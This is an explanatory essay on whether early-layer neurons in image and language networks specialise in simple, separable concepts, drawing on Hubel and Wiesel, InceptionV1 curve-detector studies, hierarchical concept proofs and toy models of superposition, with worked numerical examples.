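# Do neurons in the early layers of deep networks specialise in simple, separable concepts?

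## What the question asks

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each unit produces a single number for each input. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal settings over many examples until its outputs are mostly right. What the units in between respond to is a by-product of this training, not a programmer's decision, so researchers have to find out by experiment what a particular unit does, much as physiologists do with brain cells.

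*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) illustrates the standard account of what such experiments find for images, using a network that sorts pictures of cats, dogs and cows. The first layers detect colours and textures, later ones detect eyes, ears and fur, and still later ones detect whole animals. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) gave nearly the same sequence, from edges at particular places and angles to small arrangements of edges, then parts of familiar objects, and then the objects. They stressed that no engineer designs these steps.

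The question is whether the beginning of that account is right, that is, whether each unit in the early layers, the ones close to the input, specialises in one simple thing. This is harder to settle than it looks, partly because it combines several claims and partly because of the word "simple". It is also still disputed. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* argued against each of the reasons why much of the field had stopped studying single neurons in language models.

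### A small image network

A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function called the non-linearity. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through an example of a unit that receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Its sum is 0.666, and so is its output. Another unit in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, which give a sum of about −3.02, so its output is zero. Without the non-linearity, a stack of layers could compute nothing more than a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

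In a greyscale photograph, each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A first-layer unit might receive a three-by-three square of these pixels, with weights of −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. If the square is black on the left and white on the right, the weighted sum is 3. If the square is the same grey all over, the positive and negative terms cancel and the sum is 0. If it is white on the left and black on the right, the sum is −3, which ReLU changes to 0. The unit therefore detects vertical edges that go from dark on the left to light on the right.

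In a convolutional network, the usual type for images, the network slides these same nine weights over the whole picture to produce a map of where such edges lie. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers reserve "neuron" for one position on the map and call the whole map a "channel", but in most of the work they discuss, "neuron" means the filter applied across the whole picture. This is also more convenient, because the question is what the nine weights respond to, not where.

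A second-layer unit receives a three-by-three square of the first layer's maps. If it has positive weights for vertical edges along the left of the square and for horizontal edges along the top, it will respond most to a corner. It also has a larger receptive field, which is the region of the input that can affect a unit. With three-by-three windows that move one pixel at a time, the field is three pixels wide in the first layer, five in the second and seven in the third. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the general rule that the width starts at one pixel and each layer adds its window width minus one, multiplied by the step sizes of all the layers before it. If the first layer of the small network moved its window two pixels at a time, a third-layer unit would have a field 11 pixels wide (1 + 2 + 4 + 4).

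Language models mostly use another design, the transformer, whose input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron in a transformer as a unit in the intermediate layer of a feed-forward block, which outputs one number per token after the non-linearity. A separate mechanism called attention can bring in information from distant tokens even in the first layer, so the neuron has no small window that widens with depth.

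### Cats, and a machine modelled on them

The standard account is older than the networks it describes. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from single cells in forty anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of light on a screen. They used "receptive field" to mean the region of the retina, or of the visual field, where a stimulus can influence a cell's firing, and the term still has that meaning.

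They classed 233 of 303 cells as "simple". In a simple cell's receptive field, straight boundaries separate areas where light excites the cell from areas where light suppresses it. Some of these cells responded best to an edge lying exactly on the boundary, and others to a narrow slit of light. Turning the slit by more than five or ten degrees usually spoiled the response. Diffuse light produced almost no response. The three-by-three unit above has the same layout, with minuses on one side and pluses on the other, and it doesn't respond to uniform grey.

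The other 70 cells were "complex". These also needed an edge or slit at the right angle, but it could fall anywhere within a fairly wide field. Hubel and Wiesel proposed a chain of connections to explain both types. Cells in the relay station between eye and cortex have small round fields. If several of these cells, with fields in a row, feed one simple cell, it will prefer a line. If several simple cells with the same preferred angle and slightly different positions feed one complex cell, it will respond to that angle anywhere in its field. Hubel and Wiesel had not traced these connections, and called the schemes "obviously tentative".

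A complex cell responds to an edge in any of several positions, and Hubel and Wiesel remark that it is in a sense less selective than the simple cells that feed it. The step from simple to complex cells therefore ignores differences in position rather than combining parts into something bigger. The original hierarchy has both kinds of operation, but the story of edges, parts and objects includes only the combining.

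Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, simulated on a computer a network based on the chain from simple to complex cells. Layers of "S-cells", modelled on simple cells, alternate with layers of "C-cells", modelled on complex cells. The receptive fields grow with depth until those of the last layer cover the whole input. After the network had repeatedly been shown a set of unlabelled patterns, each pattern excited just one C-cell in the last layer, and each of those cells responded to only one pattern. Fukushima acknowledged that the biological hierarchy "does not hold in its original form", since physiologists had found relay cells with direct connections to complex cells, but kept it as a description of the main flow of information.

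The neocognitron is weak evidence that networks specialise on their own, though, because Fukushima designed it to specialise. The starting weights already gave each group of S-cells a slight preference for a different angle. The learning rule then picked the cell that responded most strongly at each position and reinforced only that cell's group. Fukushima points out that this prevents two groups from learning the same feature. Networks today learn by reducing the error of their final output, and ordinary training has no rule that each unit should have one job, so whether their early units specialise has to be tested.

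### Three claims that people run together

"Early units specialise in simple concepts" can be a claim about single units. It then means that an early layer contains a selective unit, one that responds strongly to a simple concept, such as vertical edges, and weakly to everything else.

Calling a concept separable can also mean that it is linearly separable in the layer as a whole. If the concept is a vertical edge, for example, some weighted sum of the layer's outputs, compared with a threshold, distinguishes inputs with a vertical edge from those without one. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call such a weighted combination a direction, and a single unit is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero. Separability is easy to test. A researcher collects examples and counterexamples of the concept, records the layer's outputs for each, and finds the flat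 surface that best divides the two groups. Räz describes a method that does this and takes the line perpendicular to the surface as the concept's direction.

It can also be a claim about wiring, that later units get their responses by combining the responses of earlier units, as the corner unit combines edges.

If a unit is selective for a concept, that concept is separable, since one can put all the weight on that unit. But a concept can also be separable without any selective unit, as an example with two units shows. Suppose a patch of a colour picture can contain a vertical edge, be red, both or neither. Unit A outputs 1 for an edge plus 1 for red. Unit B starts from 1 (units usually add a constant, called the bias), adds 1 for an edge and subtracts 1 for red.

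| Patch | A | B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Edge only | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Red only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge and red | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

When A outputs 1, the patch has an edge or is red, but not both. When B outputs 1, the patch has both features or neither. No threshold on A or B alone picks out the edges or the red patches. However, A + B is 3 when there is an edge and 1 when there isn't, and A − B is 1 when the patch is red and −1 when it isn't. Both concepts are therefore perfectly separable in this layer, although no unit is selective for either of them. Viewed alone, A appears to respond to two unrelated things, and Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic.

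Later layers can also recover a single concept from mixed units. A unit in the next layer with a weight of 1 on A, a weight of 1 on B and a bias of −2 will, after ReLU, output 1 for an edge and 0 otherwise. This unit is selective although neither of its inputs is. So finding a selective edge, wheel or dog unit in one layer doesn't prove that the units before it are selective.

In a plain stack of layers, later units can only draw on earlier ones, so the weakest form of the wiring claim is hardly worth testing. People argue about a stronger version, that a person can tell from the weights how a unit combines earlier ones. Olah and colleagues describe a car unit in InceptionV1, an image network, whose connections favour windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. That interpretation works only if "window" and "wheel" fairly describe the units that feed the car unit.

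### What counts as simple

A concept may be simple because it covers a small area of an image. An edge can fit into three pixels, while a dog usually needs many more. A concept may also be simple because it takes few steps to compute, which is close to the measure that Bengio (2012) uses in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*. One layer of units can detect edges, one or two more can detect corners and short curves, and a high-level abstraction is a concept that only a deep stack of layers can compute efficiently. Finally, a concept may be simple because people find it easy to name.

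A concept can be simple in one of these senses but not in another. Bengio gives "human" as an example of an abstract concept, but toddlers have a word for it. The average brightness of a photograph is a single weighted sum, but it depends on every pixel. Whether two neighbouring black-or-white pixels match is easy to state and involves only a tiny region, but no single weighted sum with a threshold can compute it. Olah and colleagues found early units that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and coarse detail on the other. These units are local and shallow, but they were unfamiliar enough to confuse the researchers at first.

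How much there is to discover depends on what "simple" means. In the small network above, a first-layer unit cannot detect a dog, because its field is only three pixels wide, and it cannot compute anything that takes two steps. If "simple" means small or shallow, then the early units of a convolutional network detect only simple things even when the weights are random. Training could still have produced nine-weight patterns that nobody can describe, so the interesting part of the claim is mostly whether each unit's pattern can be named, and whether one name is enough. The design restricts early units to small, shallow patterns, but it does not stop a unit in a late layer from responding to plain red.

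### Parts, kinds and comparisons

The standard account fits most naturally when one thing is a component of another, as a wheel is of a car or a petal is of a flower. Each part appears in its own place in the picture, and a later unit can combine the outputs of the units that detect the parts.

Many concepts are abstract relations, which do not consist in having certain parts. Some are membership of a kind, such as a dog being an animal, and others hold between things, such as two socks being the same colour. No patch of a photograph shows the part of the dog that makes it an animal, and a horse and a jellyfish have few visible parts in common. A detector for red and a detector for blue do not add up to a detector for "same", because sameness depends on how the two socks compare, whatever colour they are.

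The two sorts of relation are easy to mix up. Räz lists both "a cat is an animal" and "has four legs" in the same sentence about what a network might know about cats. Evidence that a network represents cats by combining features such as legs and fur would not show how, or whether, it represents that cats are animals.

Researchers give three broad answers. Some hold that early units detect simple features and later units combine them. Olah and colleagues write that thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons led them to think most are understandable. Others hold that a layer spreads even simple concepts over many units, and perhaps represents more concepts than it has units, so it is a mistake to look for a concept in a single unit. A third group holds that the match between unit and concept depends partly on the observer. In Räz's example, people say that a network detects aeroplanes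 when it may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

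## The view that early units detect simple features which later units combine

The evidence for this view comes mainly from inspecting trained image networks. *Learning Hierarchically-Structured Concepts* (Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn, 2019) draws on experiments by Zeiler and Fergus, in which the lower layers represented basic concepts and the higher layers represented successively higher-level ones. LeCun and colleagues also give a reason to expect something like this, which is that a network classifies images better if its later layers amplify the differences that matter for the answer and suppress the rest. In their account, a second-layer unit detects a particular arrangement of edges even if the edges move a little.

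Olah and colleagues turned the view into three claims. The first is that networks consist of features, which are directions in a layer and often single units, and that people can understand them. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, which people can also understand. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. The team called these claims speculative and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which survive and one of which was "horribly wrong".

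This is more careful than the textbook version. It allows for polysemantic units and for features that no single unit detects.

Almost everybody accepts that the first layer of an image network contains edge detectors, so the dispute is about the layers just after it. Olah's team chose curve detectors as their main test. A curve is easy to draw and only slightly more complex than an edge, and curve detectors are close enough to the input that a person can trace every connection back to it.

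### From edges to a curve

The six-by-six picture below illustrates how the combining could work. It shows the upper left part of a white shape with a rounded corner, on a black background. The map next to it shows the output of the vertical-edge unit from the small network above (−1 in the left column, 0 in the middle, +1 in the right) as it slides over the picture.

```
Picture            Vertical edges
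0 0 0 0 0 0        1 2 1 0
0 0 0 1 1 1        2 2 1 0
0 0 1 1 1 1        3 1 0 0
0 1 1 1 1 1        3 0 0 0
0 1 1 1 1 1
0 1 1 1 1 1
```

The output is 3 at the bottom left of the map, where three black pixels are opposite three white ones, but only 1 at the top left, where the right-hand column of the window has one white pixel.

Another unit in the same layer detects horizontal edges. It has the same weights turned on their side, with −1 along the top and +1 along the bottom, and its map reaches 3 at the top right. A diagonal-edge unit has the weights −1, −1, 0 in its top row, −1, 0, 1 in the middle and 0, 1, 1 at the bottom. It outputs 3 where the boundary bends, in the second row and second column of its map.

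A curve unit in the next layer can then have a weight of 1 on each of those three places (horizontal at the top right, diagonal near the middle, vertical at the bottom left), a weight of 0 everywhere else, and a bias of −6.

| Picture | Horizontal | Diagonal | Vertical | Curve unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded corner | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Square corner | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Horizontal edge below the second row | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
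| Diagonal edge in the best position | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The curve unit responds most to the rounded corner, although no earlier unit detects curves. It also responds weakly to a straight diagonal edge, which partly satisfies all three of its inputs. This weak response is a by-product of how the unit detects curves, not a separate function. With the real curve units, too, there is a question of whether such responses are by-products or separate functions.

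### Making an image that excites a unit

Nobody can read the purpose of a unit deep in a real network straight from its weights, because the weights apply to the outputs of other units. Researchers therefore often begin with feature visualisation. Shin, in *Feature Visualization*, applies this method to more than 1,500 units of InceptionV1, the network that Google researchers published in 2014 and that most of this work studies. The procedure is a loop:

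1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and record the chosen unit's output. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.
3. Calculate, for each pixel, how much the output would change if the pixel were slightly brighter.
4. Change every pixel a little in whichever direction raises the output, and go back to step 2.

For the vertical-edge unit, the answer in step 3 is the pixel's weight. Suppose the noise is close to mid-grey (0.5) and each step changes a pixel by 0.1 times its weight. Each step then brightens the three pixels on the right by 0.1 and darkens the three on the left by 0.1, which raises the weighted sum by 0.6. After five steps, the left column is roughly black, the right column is roughly white, and the sum is about 3, the highest it can be. The middle column is still noise because its pixels don't affect the unit.

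A unit in a later layer needs many more steps, because each pixel's effect depends on the rest of the image and the software has to recalculate it at each step. For the layer mixed3a, the resulting images look like textures. In the next layer, mixed3b, the textures are more complex "but are still very local", according to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, an earlier collection of such images.

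Photographs that excite a unit are ambiguous evidence of what it detects. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, gives the example of a unit in a later layer that responds to photographs of dog heads. It might detect whole heads, snouts, or a kind of fur that only grows on heads. The visualisation shows snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which suggests that the unit detects whole heads. Unlike the contents of a photograph, everything the procedure adds to the image is there because it raised the unit's output. However, the image shows how the unit behaves at its extreme, and researchers dispute how much they can infer from that about its response to ordinary photographs.

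### The first five layers of InceptionV1

Olah's team used images like these, along with photographs and the weights, to sort all 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families. A family is a group of units that detect much the same thing at different angles or in different colours.

| Layer | Units | Main families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edges at various angles; contrasts between colours |
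| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges in any of several positions; colour contrasts; coarse patterns |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines; tiny curves and corners; textures; colours |
| mixed3a | 256 | Curves; small circles and eyes; triangles; absence of colour; fine detail next to coarse detail |
| mixed3b | 480 | Boundaries of objects; larger curves, spirals and circles; fur; rough heads; colours |

The first layer fits the standard account closely. According to *Distill*, a summary of the inventory in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, 85% of the layer's units belong to two families, edges and colour contrasts. The edge units are Gabor filters, which have alternating light and dark stripes at one angle. They are messier than those in other image networks, and the team suspects this is because the training methods of 2014 adjusted the earliest layers poorly.

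Many units in conv2d1 detect an edge at one angle, mostly regardless of its exact position and which side is dark. Each unit in this layer takes input from only one image position in the layer before, so it has a single weight for each earlier unit, and a person can see from these weights how it combines them. An edge unit has positive weights for several Gabor filters at similar angles, including pairs that are exact negatives of each other, so it fires if any of them does. InceptionV1 acquired this arrangement in training rather than by design, and it is much like the one Hubel and Wiesel proposed for complex cells.

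About a quarter of the units in conv2d2 detect lines, which are longer than the edges a Gabor filter picks up. The layer also has small curve and corner detectors, and one detector for tiny circles. All of these shape units respond moderately to an incomplete version of their shape.

Some units in mixed3a respond to the absence of features that earlier units detect. A black-and-white detector, for example, has large negative weights on many colour units and hardly any large positive ones, so it fires when none of the colours is present. Other units combine curve detectors to detect small circles. The layer's triangle detectors are a less clear example, because later units seem to use them mostly to detect several edges at once.

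*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen units in mixed3a that respond to fine detail next to coarse detail, which nobody on the team would have predicted. The units probably help detect the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. This matters as evidence because researchers who expect to find curve detectors may be too quick to see them, but nobody was looking for these units. Entezari and Bair (2019) independently found something similar in AlexNet, another image network. When they showed it simple shapes of a kind previously used on monkeys, they found early-to-middle units that respond to boundaries between sharp and blurred areas.

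The view starts to fit less well at the fifth layer, mixed3b. Its boundary detectors combine several cues, such as a change of colour and a change from fine to coarse detail, and respond to a change in either direction. Some of its units detect rough heads. The team didn't think "early" or "low-level" fitted these units very well, although the layer still contains plain colour detectors. Many units have no simple description. Some, for example, respond partly to the body parts of certain animals but also to many other things.

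According to Olah's slides, the team, who had spent more time on these early layers than anyone else, had explained about 80% of the units in them. In the whole network, they understood around 3,000 of roughly 10,000 units "quite well". The 80% is a rough figure, because the team improvised the families, regarded many of them as categories of convenience, and gave some units only a few minutes' attention. For the curve units, they tried to find out whether the label was right.

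### Testing the curve units

The mixed3b layer contains ten curve detectors, each for a different orientation. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, especially if the two sides are different colours. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units detect curves, four based on the units' responses and three on the weights.

Feature visualisation produces curves for all ten curve units, even when the researchers add a term that rewards variety among the images. This makes it unlikely that a curve unit has another, equally strong trigger, but it could still have a weaker one. To check, one researcher labelled more than 800 pieces of photographs by hand for a single unit, without seeing its outputs. He sorted them into curves at the unit's preferred angle, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off that angle, and pieces with no curve.

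The labels matched the outputs well at the top of the range, where nearly every input was a curve. Weaker outputs mostly occurred with curves that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Curves more than 45 degrees off pushed the weighted sum far below zero.

The weakest outputs are more of a problem. The unit fires in only about 11% of cases, usually slightly, and many of the pictures that make it fire slightly had no curve according to the labels. The team therefore weighted each picture by the size of the output, and found that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total output. They attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noise. This explanation has some support, because a further check traced many of the supposedly wrong responses to faint curves that the researcher had missed. But 55% is some way short of proof that a unit does only one thing, and this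 was one unit out of ten.

Curves are rare in photographs, so the researchers also drew their own. These drawings let them change one property at a time, as physiologists do when they show bars of light to an animal. Some simple drawings raised a unit's output to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in had little effect on the response. Angles excited the units less than curves did, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the angle off.

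The drawings also showed that the curve units, though fairly pure, are quite fragile. A change in orientation or curvature that a person can barely see sometimes moved a unit's output by several standard deviations.

To compare the ten units, the team took photographs that excited one of them and rotated the photographs step by step. Each unit's tuning curve, a graph of its output against the angle, is a single bump around the unit's preferred angle. As one unit's output falls, its neighbour's rises. Drawn curves gave the same pattern, with two large gaps near the top of the circle and smaller ones near the bottom. Other units, which respond to curves at two angles, partly fill these gaps.

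### Reading the weights and writing them by hand

All of this describes what the curve units respond to. The remaining arguments of Olah and colleagues are about the wiring.

The mixed3a layer has simpler curve detectors, which respond to their preferred angle and also, weakly, to curves turned by 180 degrees. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each of these detectors to each curve unit in mixed3b. When the two units prefer the same angle, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, with small or negative weights around it. The later unit adds up evidence of shorter curves running in the same direction as its own curve at each point along it. When the two units prefer opposite angles, the weights along the curve are negative, which would help explain why the weak responses at 180 degrees are absent in mixed3b. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the unit's preferred angle.

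According to *Visualizing Weights*, nobody had previously matched weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms in this way. Researchers often print the weights of the first layer, which connect directly to colours in the image, but they rarely look at those of other layers. The grids are slightly simplified because the team multiplied out a narrow intermediate step between these layers of InceptionV1, which ignores one ReLU. The team also does not understand the role of many smaller weights.

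In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding of how the trained network detects curves by setting the weights of an artificial network by hand. According to Olah's slides, a small program filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors. When both networks were shown the same drawn curves, the hand-written units responded approximately as the trained ones did over a range of radii and angles.

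This is the best evidence for the view, because it is hard to write working weights for something one has misunderstood. It shows that combining edges into lines and lines into curves is enough to produce units that behave like InceptionV1's. The test used only drawings of curves, so it doesn't rule out that the smaller weights in the real network also do something else.

Later layers combine features in a similar way. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit in which separate units detect dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other over three layers, and then further units respond to a head facing either way. The team noted that the network could have used a cruder solution, responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. When they removed the unit for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right, so later layers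 depend on that unit.

### A mathematical version

Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn define a hierarchy of parts and ask what a network needs to recognise one. Concepts at level 0 are basic. Each concept at a higher level has exactly *k* children, which are its parts at the level below, and no two concepts share a child. Each concept has one neuron of its own, in the layer with the same number as the concept's level. These neurons output either 1 (they fire) or 0.

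Recognition has to work when some parts are missing, so the definition has two thresholds, *r*₁ and *r*₂. If at least a fraction *r*₂ of a concept's children are present, its neuron must fire. A child counts as present if at least that fraction of its own children are, and so on down to level 0. If the input fails the same test with the lower fraction *r*₁, the neuron must stay silent. If the input passes the test with *r*₁ but fails it with *r*₂, either result is acceptable.

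A network that does this is easy to build. Each neuron gives a weight of 1 to each of its concept's children and 0 to everything else, and it fires when the weighted sum reaches (*r*₁ + *r*₂)*k*/2. Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn work through a case with *k* = 3 and a threshold of two thirds. For example, a bird could consist of a head (eye, beak, crest), a body (wing, breast, tail) and legs (thigh, shank, claw). With *r*₁ = 1/2 and *r*₂ = 2/3, a neuron fires when its sum reaches 1.75, so at least two of its three children must be present.

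| Basic parts present | Sum for head | Sum for body | Sum for legs | Sum for bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye, beak, thigh, claw | 2 (fires) | 0 | 2 (fires) | 2 (fires) |
| Eye, beak, crest, wing, claw | 3 (fires) | 1 | 1 | 1 (silent) |

The first picture has four basic parts and counts as a bird. The second has five but does not count as one, because only the head is really there.

This also shows why the middle layer is necessary. Suppose the bird neuron received the nine basic parts directly, with weights that add up to *W*. The two lightest parts in each of the two lightest groups together weigh at most 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of *W*. The neuron must fire for these parts, so its threshold can be at most 4/9 of *W*. The whole of the heaviest group and the heaviest part of each of the other two together weigh at least 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 of *W*. The neuron must not fire for these, so its threshold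 must be higher than 5/9 of *W*. No threshold meets both conditions, whatever the individual weights are. Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn prove this for a range of values of *r*₁ and *r*₂, but only for two levels of concepts and a single layer.

They also prove that a network can learn such a hierarchy. The network must be shown each part several times before it is shown the whole. Each time, the neurons compete, and only the one with the strongest input learns. It adjusts its weights by Oja's rule, which strengthens connections from neurons that are firing but stops the weights from growing without limit. The weights from a concept's children approach 1/√*k*, or about 0.58 when *k* is 3, and the rest approach 0.

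The model is useful for showing how concepts might fit together, but it cannot show that real networks have one unit per concept. That is an assumption of the model, and competition enforces it, much as in Fukushima's neocognitron. InceptionV1 had no such competition and was not trained on edges before whole objects such as dogs. The model also leaves out the positions of the parts, which largely define a curve. Its neurons fire only when enough parts are present together. The paper leaves concepts built from "or" and "nor" for future work, but InceptionV1 uses both in its early layers, "or" in the edge units that ignore which side is dark and "nor" in the black-and-white detectors.

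Later work relaxes the assumption of one neuron per concept. Lynch (2025), in *Multi-Neuron Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Spiking Neural Networks*, gives each concept *m* neurons, any of which may fail at random before the network starts. In the main example, each concept has 320 neurons, each neuron has a 1 in 32 chance of failing, and the hierarchy has four levels above the basic one, with four children per concept. When enough parts are present, at least 233 of a top-level concept's 320 neurons then fire, except with a probability that Lynch puts at about 0.016. (That figure rounds the number of concepts involved from 341 down to 256. With all 341, the same formula gives about 0.021.)

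Lynch (2025), in *Using Single-Neuron Representations for Hierarchical Concepts as Abstractions of Multi-Neuron Representations*, then proves that one can treat the single-neuron network as a simplified description of the larger one. If the simple network recognises the right concepts, so does the version with many neurons, as long as enough of them survive. However, the sets of neurons don't overlap, so each neuron still helps to represent just one concept, and the others in its set are backups. This differs from a layer in which one unit helps to represent several concepts, so Lynch's result does not reconcile the two views.

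### Beyond one network from 2014

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from InceptionV1. Its makers trained it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that includes around a hundred kinds of dog, which probably explains the fur detectors. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in three other image networks (AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet) and in networks trained on photographs of places. They described this evidence as anecdotal, because they had not yet compared the networks systematically. But Olah says in his slides that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed mostly not to have units with meanings that people could recognise.

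More recent image networks are often vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) repeated the tuning-curve test on one. Its second layer has curve detectors that each respond to a particular angle and together cover the whole circle, as in InceptionV1. These detectors are learned directions rather than single units, so the result supports the claim that early layers represent curves but doesn't show that individual units do. The same study found early detectors for particular rows, columns or patches of the picture. Such detectors are less useful in an ordinary convolutional network, where each unit applies the same weights everywhere.

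*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) re-examined the original curve units in InceptionV1 and confirmed that they divide up the circle of possible angles, but coarsely and with gaps. A sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites a layer's outputs as a sum of a few directions) fills most of the gaps by adding more detectors, each for its own slice of the circle. The paper instead used a method trained to look for small groups of directions, called blocks, and found that a single block covered every angle.

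An angle *θ* does not need a separate detector for each of its values, because two numbers, cos *θ* and sin *θ*, specify it exactly. The block also contains a pair of the form cos 2*θ* and sin 2*θ*, which repeats after half a turn. According to *Structuring Sparsity*, this explains some early curve units that had seemed odd because they respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees.

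The 2020 tuning curves still hold, since each of the ten units does respond to curves at its own angle. But the ten units may be samples from one continuous quantity that the layer represents as a whole. If so, "a curve at this angle" describes a unit's response well but is a poor guide to how many concepts the layer has.

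## The view that simple concepts are spread over many units

If the ten curve units of mixed3b sample one continuous quantity, the layer represents an angle by the pattern of outputs across several units, rather than by whichever unit fires most. Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Smolensky had already argued for this idea, called distributed representation, in the 1980s. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts.

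Two curve units might prefer angles of 0 and 40 degrees, each with an output of 1 at its preferred angle that falls linearly to zero 40 degrees away. A curve at 20 degrees then gives outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, and a curve at 10 degrees gives 0.75 and 0.25. Together the outputs specify every angle in between, although neither unit prefers any of them. However, two faint curves in the same place, one at 0 degrees and one at 40, can also give 0.5 and 0.5. A later unit that receives only these two outputs would respond to them exactly as it would to a single curve at 20 degrees.

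People who hold this view today mostly describe it in terms of directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that directions are the natural format for a neural network because weighted sums make up most of what it computes. A unit in the next layer can read any direction in one step, whether that direction involves one unit or many, just as a unit recovered the edge from units A and B in the earlier example.

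In some parts of a network, individual units have no special role. For example, a language model starts by replacing each word with a list of numbers. If someone applied the same random rotation to all these lists and undid it in the weights that follow, every number in the lists would change but the network would behave identically. A ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. Elhage and colleagues think this encourages concepts to line up with units. They also think networks benefit from representing more concepts than they have units, which is called superposition, and that this discourages concepts from lining up with units. They built very small networks to see when superposition happens.

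### Three concepts in two units

Each of these networks receives a list of numbers *x*, one per feature ("feature" here means roughly the same as "concept"). A feature is usually 0, meaning absent, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, *h* = *Wx*, and then rebuilds the original as *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where each column of *W* is the direction for one feature and *b* is a list of biases. Training reduces the squared differences between *x* and *x*′, with more weight on the more important features.

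Suppose two units have to store three features, such as a vertical edge, redness and fur. At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so the most even arrangement spaces the three features 120 degrees apart. For example, edge could be at (0.5, 0.87), red at (0.5, −0.87) and fur at (−1, 0).

The network stores a patch of a picture by adding up the directions of the features present. It reads a feature back by multiplying each stored number by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results. A patch with only an edge is stored as 0.5 and 0.87. The reading for edge is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, which is 1. The reading for red is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.87 × 0.87, which is −0.5, and the reading for fur is also −0.5. These two false readings, called interference, are negative, so ReLU turns them into zero.

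| Present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readings (edge, red, fur) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Fur | −1 | 0 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Edge and red | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Two units store three features without error when only one feature occurs at a time. When two occur together, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three occur, they cancel out, as if the patch contained none of them.

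Unit 1 looks polysemantic because it gives 0.5 for an edge and 0.5 for red, but this depends on the triangle's orientation. Rotating all three directions by 180 degrees doesn't change the readings, which depend only on the angles between the directions. Unit 1 then has a positive output only for fur, and unit 2 only for red. Someone who looked only at what excites each unit would report a clean fur unit and a clean red unit, and would miss the edge, which lowers both outputs. So units that look clean don't rule out superposition.

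"Unit" is a slightly loose term here, since the stored numbers can be negative and the only ReLU comes at the reading step. Adding a bias of 1 to each unit would keep all the outputs in the table at zero or above, so a ReLU in the storing layer would leave them unchanged. In a transformer, the closest match to these stored numbers is the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the feed-forward neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise.

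### When sharing pays

For a version of the network without ReLU, Elhage and colleagues give a formula in which two costs compete:

*L* ≈ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ(*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

*I* is a feature's importance and *W*ᵢ is its direction. The first sum is the error from leaving features out, and the second is the error from interference. If edge, red and fur are equally important, giving edge and red a unit each and leaving fur out makes the first sum 1 and the second 0. In the triangle, the first sum is 0, but the six ordered pairs of features each have an interference of 0.25, for a total of 1.5. Without the non-linearity, sharing units therefore produces more error than leaving fur out.

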